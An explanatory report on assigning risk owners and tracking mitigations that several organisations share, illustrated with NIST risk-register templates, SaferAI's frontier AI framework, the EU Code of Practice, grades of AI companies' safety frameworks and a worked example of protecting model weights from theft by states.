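# Assigning owners and tracking status for risk mitigations shared between organisations

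## What a risk register records and why each risk gets one owner

A risk register is an organisation's list of things that might go wrong for it. Each entry describes one risk, estimates its size, and records the planned response, the person responsible, and the progress made so far. Companies and government departments keep registers so that managers can quickly see which risks are largest and whom to ask about them. The method suits risks that an organisation can deal with by itself, but it works less well when a mitigation (a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe) requires two or more independent organisations to each do their part. Many of the protections proposed against the dangers of advanced AI are shared mitigations of this kind.

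One example of a shared risk is the theft of an AI model's weights by a foreign state. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. The developer can vet its staff and restrict access to the files. But the files may sit in a cloud company's data centre, on chips that a third company designed, and the people who know most about the hostile state's hackers probably work for a security agency, which may not be free to share what it knows. Even if three of these four organisations do their part well, the weights can still leak through the fourth. The developer's head of security is the obvious choice for the risk's owner, but she has no authority over the chip maker.

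### The fields, with one entry filled in

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the IR 8286 series of reports on keeping cybersecurity risk registers and feeding them into the management of an organisation's other risks. The main report, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), gives a template with twelve fields and fills it in for an imaginary company. One entry deals with a lost computer.

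| Field | What goes in it | The entry |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A number for referring to the risk | 5 |
| Priority | Its rank among the entries | 2 |
| Description | The scenario, briefly | Someone loses a portable workstation containing digital designs, e.g. by leaving it in a taxi |
| Category | A heading for grouping similar risks | System and communications protection |
| Likelihood | The probability before any response | 0.8 |
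| Impact | The consequences without further response | 0.7 |
| Exposure rating | Likelihood and impact combined | 56% (moderate) |
| Response type | Accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid | Mitigate |
| Response cost | An estimate | $275,000 |
| Response description | What the company will do | Encrypt the disks, set up remote tracking, make sure that backups of the designs exist |
| Risk owner | The party who answers for the risk | Jeffrey Contreras |
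| Status | The current condition of the risk | Updated |

Quinn and colleagues want the description to set out a chain of cause and effect: a hurricane causes a storm surge, the surge floods the data centre, the water damages critical file servers, and the business loses revenue while they are down. An entry like "I'm worried about floods" is useless because nobody can estimate a likelihood or cost from it.

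Likelihood and impact then combine into exposure, in this case by multiplication (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). The impact score has no unit, so the resulting 56% is an index for ranking entries, not the probability of an event. An estimate in money is more informative where the data allow it. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a companion report, gives an example in which a natural disaster has a 10% chance of cutting a company's communications lines, at a cost of $1.5 million. The exposure is therefore $150,000. Insurance against the loss would cost $150,000 a year, and burying the lines would cost $250,000 once. After several experts confirm that the 10% is reasonable, the managers in the example bury the lines. A cost field next to the exposure field lets them compare the cost of each response with the exposure.

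The four response types cover all of the company's options. It can accept the risk and keep watching it, transfer part of the consequences to someone else (usually an insurer), mitigate the risk, or avoid it by giving up the activity that creates it. NIST deliberately leaves "ignore" off the list because a company that ignores a risk has accepted it without admitting it.

Status is the weakest field in the template. The lost workstation's status is "Updated", so a reader cannot tell whether anyone has encrypted any disks. The same register marks a disaster that cuts off customers as "Closed" beside a plan to buy insurance, although NIST warns of a nearly identical case that insurance does not reduce customers' frustration. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), in *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight*, ask for a consistent set of labels and suggest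 open, closed, pending, waived and transferred, or a short explanation such as acceptance pending a named committee's review.

Much of what an outsider would want to check is in a separate, longer document that NIST calls a risk detail record. There, an organisation records dates, detailed plans, the people who carry out particular tasks, and any contracts with outside partners. The register template also has no column for residual risk, the risk that remains after the response, although according to the main report's text practitioners should enter it in one.

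### What makes someone an owner

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk" in its vocabulary standard, ISO 31073 (formerly ISO Guide 73). A risk owner needs both. Accountability means having to answer for the result, even when other people do the work, and an owner who lacks it can neglect the risk and face no consequences. Authority is the power to choose the response, pay for it and tell people to carry it out. Without that power, an accountable owner can only ask others for help.

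NIST's reports differ slightly in how they define a risk owner. The main report's entry for the owner field mentions a party "responsible and accountable" for the risk but not authority, which the companion reports add. In the *Staging* report, Quinn and colleagues require the owner to have both accountability and authority, and to stay constantly informed about the conditions that affect the risk. NIST also describes the owner as the one who owns the loss if the risk scenario occurs.

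Several other people may have "owner" in their title, and a register becomes confusing when it lists them all in the same column. Suppose the company with the missing workstation gives an engineer until the end of March to encrypt every portable machine. She is an action owner, and her part ends when she finishes that task. A colleague who runs the remote-tracking service from then on and makes sure new machines join it is a control owner, a term more common among auditors than in NIST's template. Contreras remains the risk owner. He decided that the measures were worth $275,000, and he will have to answer to the directors if a rival obtains the designs anyway.

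The system owner, who develops, runs or maintains a computer system, can also be outside the company. In NIST's example, a cloud provider operates an application, and the risk owner is a business unit in another company. The application processes that unit's data. The unit bears the loss, but it has only as much control over the provider as the contract allows.

Many organisations keep such roles apart with a RACI chart. The rows are tasks, the columns are roles, and each cell holds a letter: R for whoever is responsible for doing the work, A for whoever is accountable, C for those the team must consult, and I for those it must inform. For "encrypt every portable workstation", the engineer would get the R and Contreras the A. The designers might get a C, since encryption could slow their software, and the legal department might get an I. By convention, a row can have any number of Rs but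 must have exactly one A.

That last rule comes from management practice, and NIST does not impose it. Quinn and colleagues recommend the chart but elsewhere refer to "one or more accountable risk owners" for a risk. They also accept that an organisation may separate responsibility from accountability. For example, a federal agency might make a system owner responsible for an information system's risks and an authorizing official accountable for them. Their sample register lists two people, Jemima Daugherty and Carly Hickman, for its top-priority risk, a ransomware attack. Hickman is the backup, so only one person answers for the risk at a time.

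### The argument for a single name

People in groups tend to leave things to each other. In a well-known experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were listening too. These percentages are a poor guide to how co-owners of a risk behave, because co-owners are not strangers in a laboratory and have months rather than minutes to act. The mechanism carries over more easily, since two people who share an entry can each assume that the other has dealt with it, even if neither is lazy.

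A sole owner also has to decide how to respond to the risk. NIST describes several ways organisations accept a risk without anyone deciding to: the money runs out and the work slips, people disagree about how much risk the policy permits, or nobody plans a response. It asserts, without naming cases, that many notorious security incidents happened because senior leaders did not know that managers below them were accepting serious risks. When the register names one owner, a senior leader can demand a decision from that person, who cannot plausibly point to a colleague.

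In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) noted that many officials contribute to any government decision, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. He rejected the common approaches of blaming the person at the top, who may not have known what was going on or may have had little control over it, and blaming the whole group, which hides each member's part. Thompson wanted to hold individuals responsible for what they had contributed and to consider their excuses one by one.

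Naming an owner for each risk only partly solves the problem of many hands, though writers on risk often treat it as a solution. It establishes in advance who must explain what happened, which helps a board, a regulator or an injured member of the public, but it does not determine who deserves the blame. An owner who answers for a failure merely because of her post is in much the same position as the person at the top in the approach that Thompson rejected.

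### The argument against

A register can do harm if it names an owner who lacks authority, because that person can be blamed for a risk they could not control. Another sample register from Quinn and colleagues lists a security failure at a partner company that causes data loss or an outage. They rate the damage to reputation and to the mission as high. The owner is Ernest Woods of Procurement. He can write protection and notification duties into contracts and have the most important suppliers assessed, but he cannot install a patch on a supplier's server. Even inside his own company, the planned response depends on an agreement between the chief financial officer and the chief executive, a report from the legal department, and recommendations from the heads of information and of security. Woods is a sensible choice to keep the record, but it is doubtful that he has "accountability and authority"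 in ISO's sense, and he would be easy to blame after a leak.

Other critics object to the register itself. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organisations increasingly manage a secondary risk, the risk to their own reputation, and produce records mainly to defend themselves later. In *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009), written after the financial crisis, he added that enterprise risk management had given banks processes that auditors could check, but had poorly represented the risks from connections between institutions. Helga Drummond, who studies decision-making, argued in a 2011 article on management information systems that tools such as registers can lull managers into thinking they control more than they do.

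A defender of registers can concede much of this. NIST itself calls lists of risks "of little value" without analysis, response and monitoring. Power did not compare firms that keep registers with firms that don't, so his essays cannot show that registers made matters worse. His remark about connections is harder to answer. A register lists risks separately and gives each one an owner, but a danger that arises because several organisations depend on one another does not naturally fit any single entry. An organisation can complete all its own entries while that danger grows.

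For an ordinary risk inside one company, having a single owner seems better on balance. The objection about scapegoats is an objection to choosing the wrong person, which a company can fix by moving the entry up to somebody with more power.

### How entries travel upward, and where they stop

NIST's series provides a procedure for that remedy. A large organisation has many registers, one for each important computer system, and the *Staging* report by Quinn and colleagues explains how to combine them level by level.

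Managers first copy the entries into one place and label each with its origin, so that risk 1 from system A becomes A-1. They then convert the entries to a common format. If one department rates priority as high, medium or low and the next level up uses 1, 2 and 3, someone has to record how the two scales correspond. The last step, merging similar risks, takes judgment. For example, three units may each have listed the theft of different confidential documents, such as merger plans, marketing plans and legal files. A manager can merge these into a single risk, as long as the new description preserves differences that affect likelihood or impact. If two units decided to mitigate the risk and the third decided to accept it, the combined register can list the risk once for each response, or once with both, but the managers should find out why the units disagreed.

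The merged entry needs a new owner because the previous owners had authority only over their own systems. Quinn and colleagues suggest someone who represents the larger organisation, such as the general manager of a business unit, and advise checking regularly, perhaps monthly, that this is still the right person. At the top level, the cybersecurity entries join the financial, legal and other risks in an enterprise risk register. Senior leaders select the most important of these risks for a short ranked list called the enterprise risk profile. Lower-level owners keep their duties throughout.

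An enterprise can always find an owner for a risk that two departments share by going up the hierarchy to someone with authority over both. This works even in an organisation as sprawling as the US Department of Commerce, which Quinn and colleagues use as an example, because the Census Bureau and the weather service have a common superior.

Two separate companies usually have no shared level above them, so the roll-up of risk registers ends with each company. The series defines an enterprise as the top of its hierarchy and describes no register above it. It mentions outsiders as partners, suppliers or interested parties. A table of those who oversee the enterprise lists regulators alongside the board and the chief executive, and their typical duties are to hold management to account and receive progress reports. The table assigns nobody to carry out part of the response on a regulator's behalf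 or to merge one company's entries with another's.

An organisation can use a risk register to record its own exposure to another organisation's failure. In a sample profile that Quinn and colleagues adapt from government guidance, "Agency X" may miss its targets because its partner organisations lack capacity. The agency gives the partners technical help and plans to monitor them through quarterly reports. It expects the likelihood to fall from high to medium and the impact to stay high. The owner is the agency's own programme office, which can advise the partners and read their reports but has no evident power to make them hire anyone. That is enough for many suppliers, because a customer can take its business elsewhere. It is much less reassuring if the partner has no substitute, or if the harm would fall mostly on people outside either organisation.

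Both conditions are common in frontier AI, where the work of preventing a serious harm may fall to half a dozen kinds of organisation. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. Third-party evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test those models or their safeguards from outside. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon supply the data centres, and Nvidia designs many of the chips in them. A single firm may hold more than one of these roles, as Google does by training models, renting out computing power and designing chips. Regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office, enforce legal duties. AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, study and test models for governments, generally without a regulator's powers. Security agencies, such as the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security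 Centre, have information about hostile states that no company could obtain alone. A regulator can compel a developer within the limits of a statute, and a developer can hold a cloud company to a contract, but none of these organisations can give orders to all the others.

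## Assigning owners inside an AI company

A mitigation shared between a frontier developer and its cloud provider needs an owner at each organisation, partly so that the provider's staff know whom to call when a control slips. The developer cannot command the provider, but it can decide which of its own people is responsible for its part of the mitigation, and it has to do this first.

### A register built for AI models

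The NIST template has no field for how capable an AI model has become, although the danger depends heavily on that. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register with such a field. The framework comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, and takes much of its approach from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

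Campos and colleagues' register has six fields. The table fills them in for one risk, that criminals steal a model's weights and use the model to break into other companies' networks. The link between the 60% score and security level 3 is an example they call fictional, and the other values are also made up.

| Field | What goes in it | The entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | The individual in the company who answers for managing the risk | Head of Research |
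| Risk level | Inherent risk (before mitigation) and residual risk, for the company's riskiest model | Chance per year of more than $500 million in damage: 10% inherent, 4% residual |
| Key risk indicators | Measurable signs of how large the danger is | 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises |
| Mitigation status and key control indicators | Measurable signs of how well the mitigations work | Security level 2 |
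| Mapping | The control level that each level of danger requires, and the residual risk to expect | At 60% on Cybench, security level 3, to keep the chance below 1% per year |
| Action plan | Steps, deadlines, people and resources | Head of Security to reach level 3 by the end of June; training on hold until then |

The security levels come from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. They run from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which should withstand the most capable states. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.

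The model in the entry has crossed the 60% threshold, so the company needs level 3 but has only level 2. Campos and colleagues require a company in this situation to pause development until its controls are good enough.

The mapping depends on three quantities: the tolerance (the most risk the company will accept), the threshold for the risk indicator, and the threshold for the control indicator. Once the company fixes two, the third follows. Suppose thieves have a 20% chance per year of getting the weights at security level 2 and a 4% chance at level 3, and a model scoring 60% would give them a 20% chance of causing more than $500 million in damage. The residual risk is 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% at level 2 and 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.8% at level 3. If the tolerance is 1%, level 3 is enough. Now suppose a more capable model raises the thieves' chance of causing that damage to 50%. Level 3 would leave a risk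 of 2%, so the company would have to improve its security again or do without the new model. Campos and colleagues think developers will often have to do without the model, because few mitigations exist for the gravest risks and capability is the main thing a developer can vary.

Campos and colleagues concede that nobody can yet fill in such numbers with much confidence. They suggest surveying experts over several rounds. The experts might, for example, identify the tasks a model would have to perform before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points, and those tasks would become the risk indicator.

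Even with rough numbers, the mapping improves on a status like "Updated", because anyone with access to the register can compare the level reached with the level required. It also gives the owner less discretion. The Head of Research can't let a bad score pass, but when the product team asks for one more month of training, he can point to a rule that everyone accepted before the score came in.

A risk owner should not set the risk tolerance, because he could then raise it, say from 1% to 5%, whenever he would otherwise have to stop. Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does by limiting catastrophic failures in aircraft to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Until a regulator does so for AI, they want developers to set a tolerance, write it down, and consult the public about it.

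Like NIST's, this register covers only the company itself. The owner is an individual within the organisation, and none of the six fields is for an outside party. If the weights sit in a cloud company's data centre, the Head of Security can only list the cloud company's tasks in the action plan and follow up on them. But the developer needs nobody's permission to put a hold on training, so an owner with that power can refuse to continue until the outside parties have completed their tasks. Strong security takes a long time to build, so Campos and colleagues advise developers to forecast which thresholds a model will cross and start on the controls before the final training run.

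### Who owns the risk and who watches the owner

The EU has published a fuller division of these duties. Its AI Act places obligations on the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must obey the Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines. Commitment 8 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code, covers responsibilities within the company, and its Measure 8.1 distinguishes four duties.

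| Duty | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates risk | A committee of the board, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Managing the risks, and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, e.g. the Head of Research or Head of Product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with that work, checking it, and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run those activities, e.g. a Chief Risk Officer |
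| Assurance | Giving the board an opinion on whether the arrangements are adequate | E.g. a Chief Audit Executive, with internal auditors and, where appropriate, external ones |

The last column is a safe harbour, meaning that the Commission presumes a company has fulfilled the measure if it adopts all four arrangements. A company may use other arrangements that suit its structure. Smaller companies get lighter versions, such as a single board member in place of a committee. The executives who own the risks also assign parts of them to the managers of particular research areas or products. The Code calls all four duties "responsibilities", although the second is what ISO would call risk ownership.

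The executives who run research or products own the risks because they can change what causes them. The Head of Research decides what the company trains and for how long. If the Chief Risk Officer owned the risk, she would be accountable for models that somebody else was building and would have to ask the Head of Research for every change. She would be in the same position as Ernest Woods of Procurement in NIST's sample register.

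The executive who monitors risk needs distance from research and product development. An executive who has promised a new model by March has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favourably, and if he also writes the risk assessment, perhaps nobody else will notice the ambiguity. The European Commission therefore bars the monitoring executive from also running either activity. Campos and colleagues separate the roles too. Their Chief Risk Officer is responsible for the risk management process and advises and challenges the owners, but makes no risk decisions. They expect deadlines and performance targets to take priority over managing risk if nobody holds that post.

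The obvious weakness is that the executive who owns the risk also has the most to gain from going ahead. Banks divided duties in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis, under a system called the "three lines of defence". The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the system had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money.

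The same thing could easily happen at an AI company. Measure 8.1 gives the monitor no veto, and Campos and colleagues give her only the right to challenge. If she and the Head of Research disagree about whether a model is safe enough, the dispute presumably goes to the chief executive or the board, and the training run may well continue until they decide. A company could give the monitor more weight with little effort by pausing the work until somebody senior resolves the dispute in writing.

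Measure 8.2 helps a little by covering the staff, money, information and computing power that people with these duties should have. Computing power matters because safety tests need the same scarce chips as training, and a monitor who relies on the Head of Research for them is not very independent. Measure 8.3 adds some signs of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against those who take concerns to the authorities.

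### What twelve companies had put in writing

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, a number of AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing the severe risks of their models, and twelve companies had done so by 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from Campos and colleagues. A framework could earn 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the matter, 50% means it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100% means it could hardly be better. A firm promise ("we will") earned more than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the criteria on governance, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

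For full marks on risk ownership, a framework should specify the ultimate owner of each risk. At a minimum, it should state that the company has made particular executives risk owners. Microsoft scored highest, with 75%, because it delegates the authority to manage risks to designated senior executives. Nvidia and Anthropic got 50%. The other nine companies scored 25% or less, and four of them scored zero.

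The table compares ownership with three related criteria, for eight of the twelve companies.

| Company | Risk owners | Management risk committee | Policy to halt development | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| G42 | 0% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
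| OpenAI | 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The companies that identified risk owners most clearly were mostly not the clearest about when they would stop development. Microsoft designated owners, but Stelling and colleagues found its threshold for pausing vague. Meta clearly committed to stopping development if its mitigations failed, but did not make clear who owned the risks. Only Anthropic reached 50% on both ownership and stopping.

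Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for having a management-level risk committee, so the median was also 0%. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of four named posts, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk. That score deserves some caution because SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. A committee also does not replace an owner, and G42 scored zero for risk owners.

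The median score for governance as a whole was 20%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every point would have scored 75%, so it would not have needed to invent much. Governance is the easiest part of risk management to borrow because banks and nuclear plants have had risk officers and audit departments for decades, whereas nobody has a settled method for estimating how likely an AI model is to help cause a disaster.

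Stelling and colleagues graded documents and did not look inside the companies, so a firm with an excellent private register that includes owners' names could still get a zero. A company can also fail to do what its documents say. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. Ownership makes up only about 1.6% of the total mark, so the overall rankings and scores, such as Microsoft's 18%, show little about how well a company assigns owners.

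The criteria for governance posts also overlap too much. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its framework, earned the company 50% for risk ownership and 75% for having an independent risk officer, although Campos and colleagues want different people to hold those two jobs. Stelling and colleagues noted that they couldn't tell from the policy whether the officer made the decisions or checked them. The fault is more in the policy than in the scoring, and a partner company would be just as unsure about what the officer could decide.

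### Who can stop the work

The May 2025 version, which Stelling and colleagues graded, gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer duties that included "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions". The officer and the chief executive together made "the ultimate determination" about whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The officer could stop a training run that needed approval by withholding it, so of all the published roles this came closest to a named person with authority to stop work. It's less clear what would have happened if the chief executive had disagreed.

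Anthropic has since changed the rules around that post. It comprehensively rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) in February 2026, and the policy reached version 3.3 in May. The rewrite removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic is the only company in the table with 50% on both ownership and halting, but it has now given up much of what earned it the halting score.

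Version 3.1, from April 2026, clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. The company would have that freedom without a policy, and the clarification does not establish who inside the company may use it. Version 3.2 gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board of directors. The Trust can now request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Better-informed trustees may well ask harder questions, but none of these powers lets them halt training. Anthropic mentions no change to the Responsible Scaling Officer's job in its notes on the successive versions, but the policy has been completely rewritten, so the approval power of 2025 may not have survived intact.

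Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations. "Leadership" made all final decisions, including whether to accept residual risk, and could do so without the group. Above Leadership, the board and its Safety and Security Committee could demand information, and the board could reverse a decision. A body could therefore stop a release, but the framework did not identify an individual who could do so day to day. These arrangements may be out of date, because Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules.

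Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who reviews its models. Version 2.0 named three councils that might review a model, including the AGI Safety Council. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced the names with an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for the change, yet they still praise it for those councils in their summary of its strengths. Google may well have kept all three, but outsiders now have less information about who could halt a training run.

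xAI's framework of August 2025 allows the company to shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", but only in the form that it "may" do so. It does somewhat better than Google DeepMind on ownership, though Stelling and colleagues found the details sparse. An earlier draft had used "would" in several places where the final text has "may". For staff, the difference is practical. An engineer who believes that the company *will* shut down a dangerous system can hold a manager to it, but under "may" the manager can reply that he has considered the option.

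Microsoft's designated executives have the clearest authority on paper to manage the risks assigned to them. It is less clear whether they can stop a project against the product team's wishes, because the threshold for a pause is vague. Nvidia's framework refers to risk management teams with "the authority and expertise to intervene", which is the right sort of power, but it does not specify the roles within those teams.

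### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some of this wording enforceable. It requires large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover models the company uses internally as well as those it releases, and describe the internal governance that ensures the company follows its own processes. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should make it harder to weaken a framework quietly, as Stelling and colleagues suspect some companies have done.

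The law leaves the form of that governance to the company. It does not require a named owner for each risk, a monitor separate from the business, or anyone with the authority to halt training. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because the state can more easily check a promise that the Head of Research will halt training at a stated score than a promise of review by "the appropriate governance function". Each fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so embarrassment may be the greater deterrent.

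The EU's Code sets stricter requirements for roles. Its signatories must describe in their frameworks how they have allocated the four duties, and must send those frameworks to the Commission's AI Office. But a regulator could read a compliant description and not know who can stop a training run outside working hours.

A partner organisation can ask for ownership details directly instead of relying on public documents. A cloud company that stores a developer's weights can ask the developer to name the owner's post, a deputy, and the decisions that either can make without asking anyone, including pausing training. The developer has good reason to ask the same of the cloud company. Neither request requires a new law, and both can go into their existing contract.

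## Dividing a shared mitigation into parts that someone can own

A developer and its cloud company may know whom to call at each other's offices without having agreed who does what. ISO's test for a risk owner is accountability plus authority, and neither company can pass it for a job as large as "keep foreign states from stealing the weights", because neither has authority over all of it. The test is much easier to pass if they split the job into smaller conditions until a single organisation has authority over each one.

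The procedure has five steps.

1. State the outcome so that anyone can later tell whether it happened. "Better security" won't do. "No hostile state obtains the weights of a covered model before the end of 2028" will, once the participants agree which models it covers.
2. List everything that must be true for the outcome to hold, without asking yet who would do it.
3. Find who has authority over each condition, meaning who could decide on it without anyone else's permission. That organisation may still need help, which the register records as a dependency.
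4. Write one action for each authority, with an owner inside that organisation. If two organisations each control half of a condition, write two actions.
5. Mark the conditions that nobody controls, and leave them in the register.

Listing the conditions a mitigation needs in order to work, and then finding an owner for each, exposes any condition that nobody is responsible for. If the plan is instead assembled from what each participant offers to do, everyone can be busy while a necessary condition is missing. Starting from the conditions is slower and more awkward, since a company may have to admit to a rival or a regulator that its security depends on a supplier it cannot control.

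People will probably be most tempted to skip step 5. An empty owner cell looks like unfinished work, so someone enters the name of whoever seems closest to the task, as NIST's fictional company did when it made a procurement manager responsible for a partner's security. It is better to leave the cell empty and ask someone to watch the condition and report any change.

### How the parts combine

How to divide the work also depends on how the contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, imagined a low-lying island where each resident owns a slice of the coast and builds a dike along it, as high as he likes. In a storm the sea comes over the lowest dike and floods everybody, so any extra height on the other dikes is wasted. Hirshleifer contrasted this with cases in which only the best contribution counts, as when several anti-missile batteries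 fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applies these two cases to computer systems that depend on several parties, along with the more familiar case in which efforts add up. Each case calls for a different kind of ownership.

| Rule | What the result depends on | Example from AI | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of the contributions | Recognising a hacking group from scraps of suspicious traffic at several developers | A quota for each party, and somebody who counts the total |
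| Weakest link | The lowest contribution | Keeping equally capable models secret at several firms | An owner for every link, one minimum standard, and help for the weakest |
| Best shot | The highest contribution | Designing a chip that keeps weights encrypted while it uses them | One owner with enough money, perhaps a backup, and a duty to share the result |

Varian then worked out how much effort each party would choose if it considered only its own interest. A party stops adding effort when v × P′(F) = c. Here v is what it would lose if the system failed, c is the cost of one more unit of effort, and F is the combined effort (a sum, a minimum or a maximum). P′(F) is how much one more unit of combined effort raises the chance that the system does not fail.

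Suppose a unit of effort costs $1 million, and a failure would cost a large firm $1 billion and a small firm $50 million. The large firm will keep adding units until the next one would reduce the chance of failure by less than 0.1 percentage points, while the small firm will stop when the reduction falls below 2 points. If security depends on the firms' combined effort, the large firm will continue alone well past the small firm's stopping point, so the small firm can contribute nothing and still benefit. If security depends on whichever firm does least, the large firm's extra effort achieves nothing, and the system can be no more secure than the small firm wants it to be.

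Neither firm's figure includes the harm to the public, so even the large firm stops too early. Varian found that making parties pay for damage regardless of fault does not in general produce the right effort in the weakest-link case, and that a standard of care is needed, with liability for whoever falls below it. A shared register can reflect this by putting the same minimum standard in every firm's closure criterion (the evidence, agreed in advance, required to close an action). The large firm can also pay for some of the small firm's security, and may well want to, because it values each improvement twenty times as much.

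### What one careless firm costs

Suppose three developers hold equivalent weights, so a thief needs to steal from only one of them, and the thefts are statistically independent. If the yearly chances of theft are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

| Situation | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | At least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are careful | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14.3% |
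| C is careless | 5% | 5% | 30% | 36.8% |
| A and B improve further | 1% | 1% | 30% | 31.4% |
| C catches up instead | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14.3% |

The total falls by only 5.4 percentage points when A and B cut their own risks by four-fifths, but by more than 22 points when C catches up with them. If A and B became impossible to rob, the total would still be 30%.

Cutting C's risk by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.90 points, only somewhat more than the roughly 0.67 points from the same cut at A. The larger difference is that C can cut 25 points before it matches A and B, which have only 5 points each. C's first improvements are probably also the cheapest, because a careless firm has more easy things left to fix.

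Real thefts would not be independent, since a flaw in a chip that all three firms use would expose them together. The conclusion about C still holds, because with C at 30% and the others at 5%, the chance of at least one theft would be 30% if the thefts coincided as often as possible and 40% if they never coincided. A state that finds A and B too difficult may also put more people on C, which would cancel some of the benefit of A's and B's work.

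The assumption that the weights are equivalent matters more. If A's model is a year ahead of the others, a state that steals C's weights gets a less dangerous model, and A's own security is much more important than it appears in the table.

Inside one developer's supply chain, the parts of a mitigation may also back each other up. Suppose the developer's access controls and the cloud company's encryption each have a 20% chance of failing, independently. If a thief has to defeat both, the chance of theft is 4%. If either failure is enough to allow theft, the chance is 36%. The participants should find out which case applies before they divide the work, because adding a second barrier behind a weak one may be cheaper than perfecting the weak one.

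### RAND's levels and the need for outside help

The five security levels that Campos and colleagues borrowed come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights and sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, with a security level for each class. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable of them.

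Nevo and colleagues judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. For example, no company can search intelligence files for an employee's name, so a developer that listed "reach level 5" in its own register would be claiming authority it does not have.

The judgement is from 2024, but it still had support in 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy that year, also maintains that level 5 is out of reach for now. Companies are still at the research stage. In April, Anthropic reported that it had launched "moonshot" projects, which look for unconventional ways to protect its systems from the best-resourced attackers. It has since begun to set up new computing systems to protect model weights,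 as CNN reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### A joint entry

The table below applies the procedure to the theft of model weights by states. The organisations, dates and numbers are imaginary. The outcome, from step 1, is that no hostile state obtains the weights of a covered model before the end of 2028. Developers A, B and C have equivalent models, and C is the careless one, so the yearly chance of at least one theft starts at 36.8%. The participants aim to reduce this to 14.3%.

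| Owner | Action | Depends on | Date | Closure criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, Head of Security | Move the weights to an isolated cluster and require two people to approve any copy | The cloud company's cluster; the agency's briefing | 30 April 2027 | An outside team with an employee's access spends four weeks trying to remove a dummy file of the same size, and fails |
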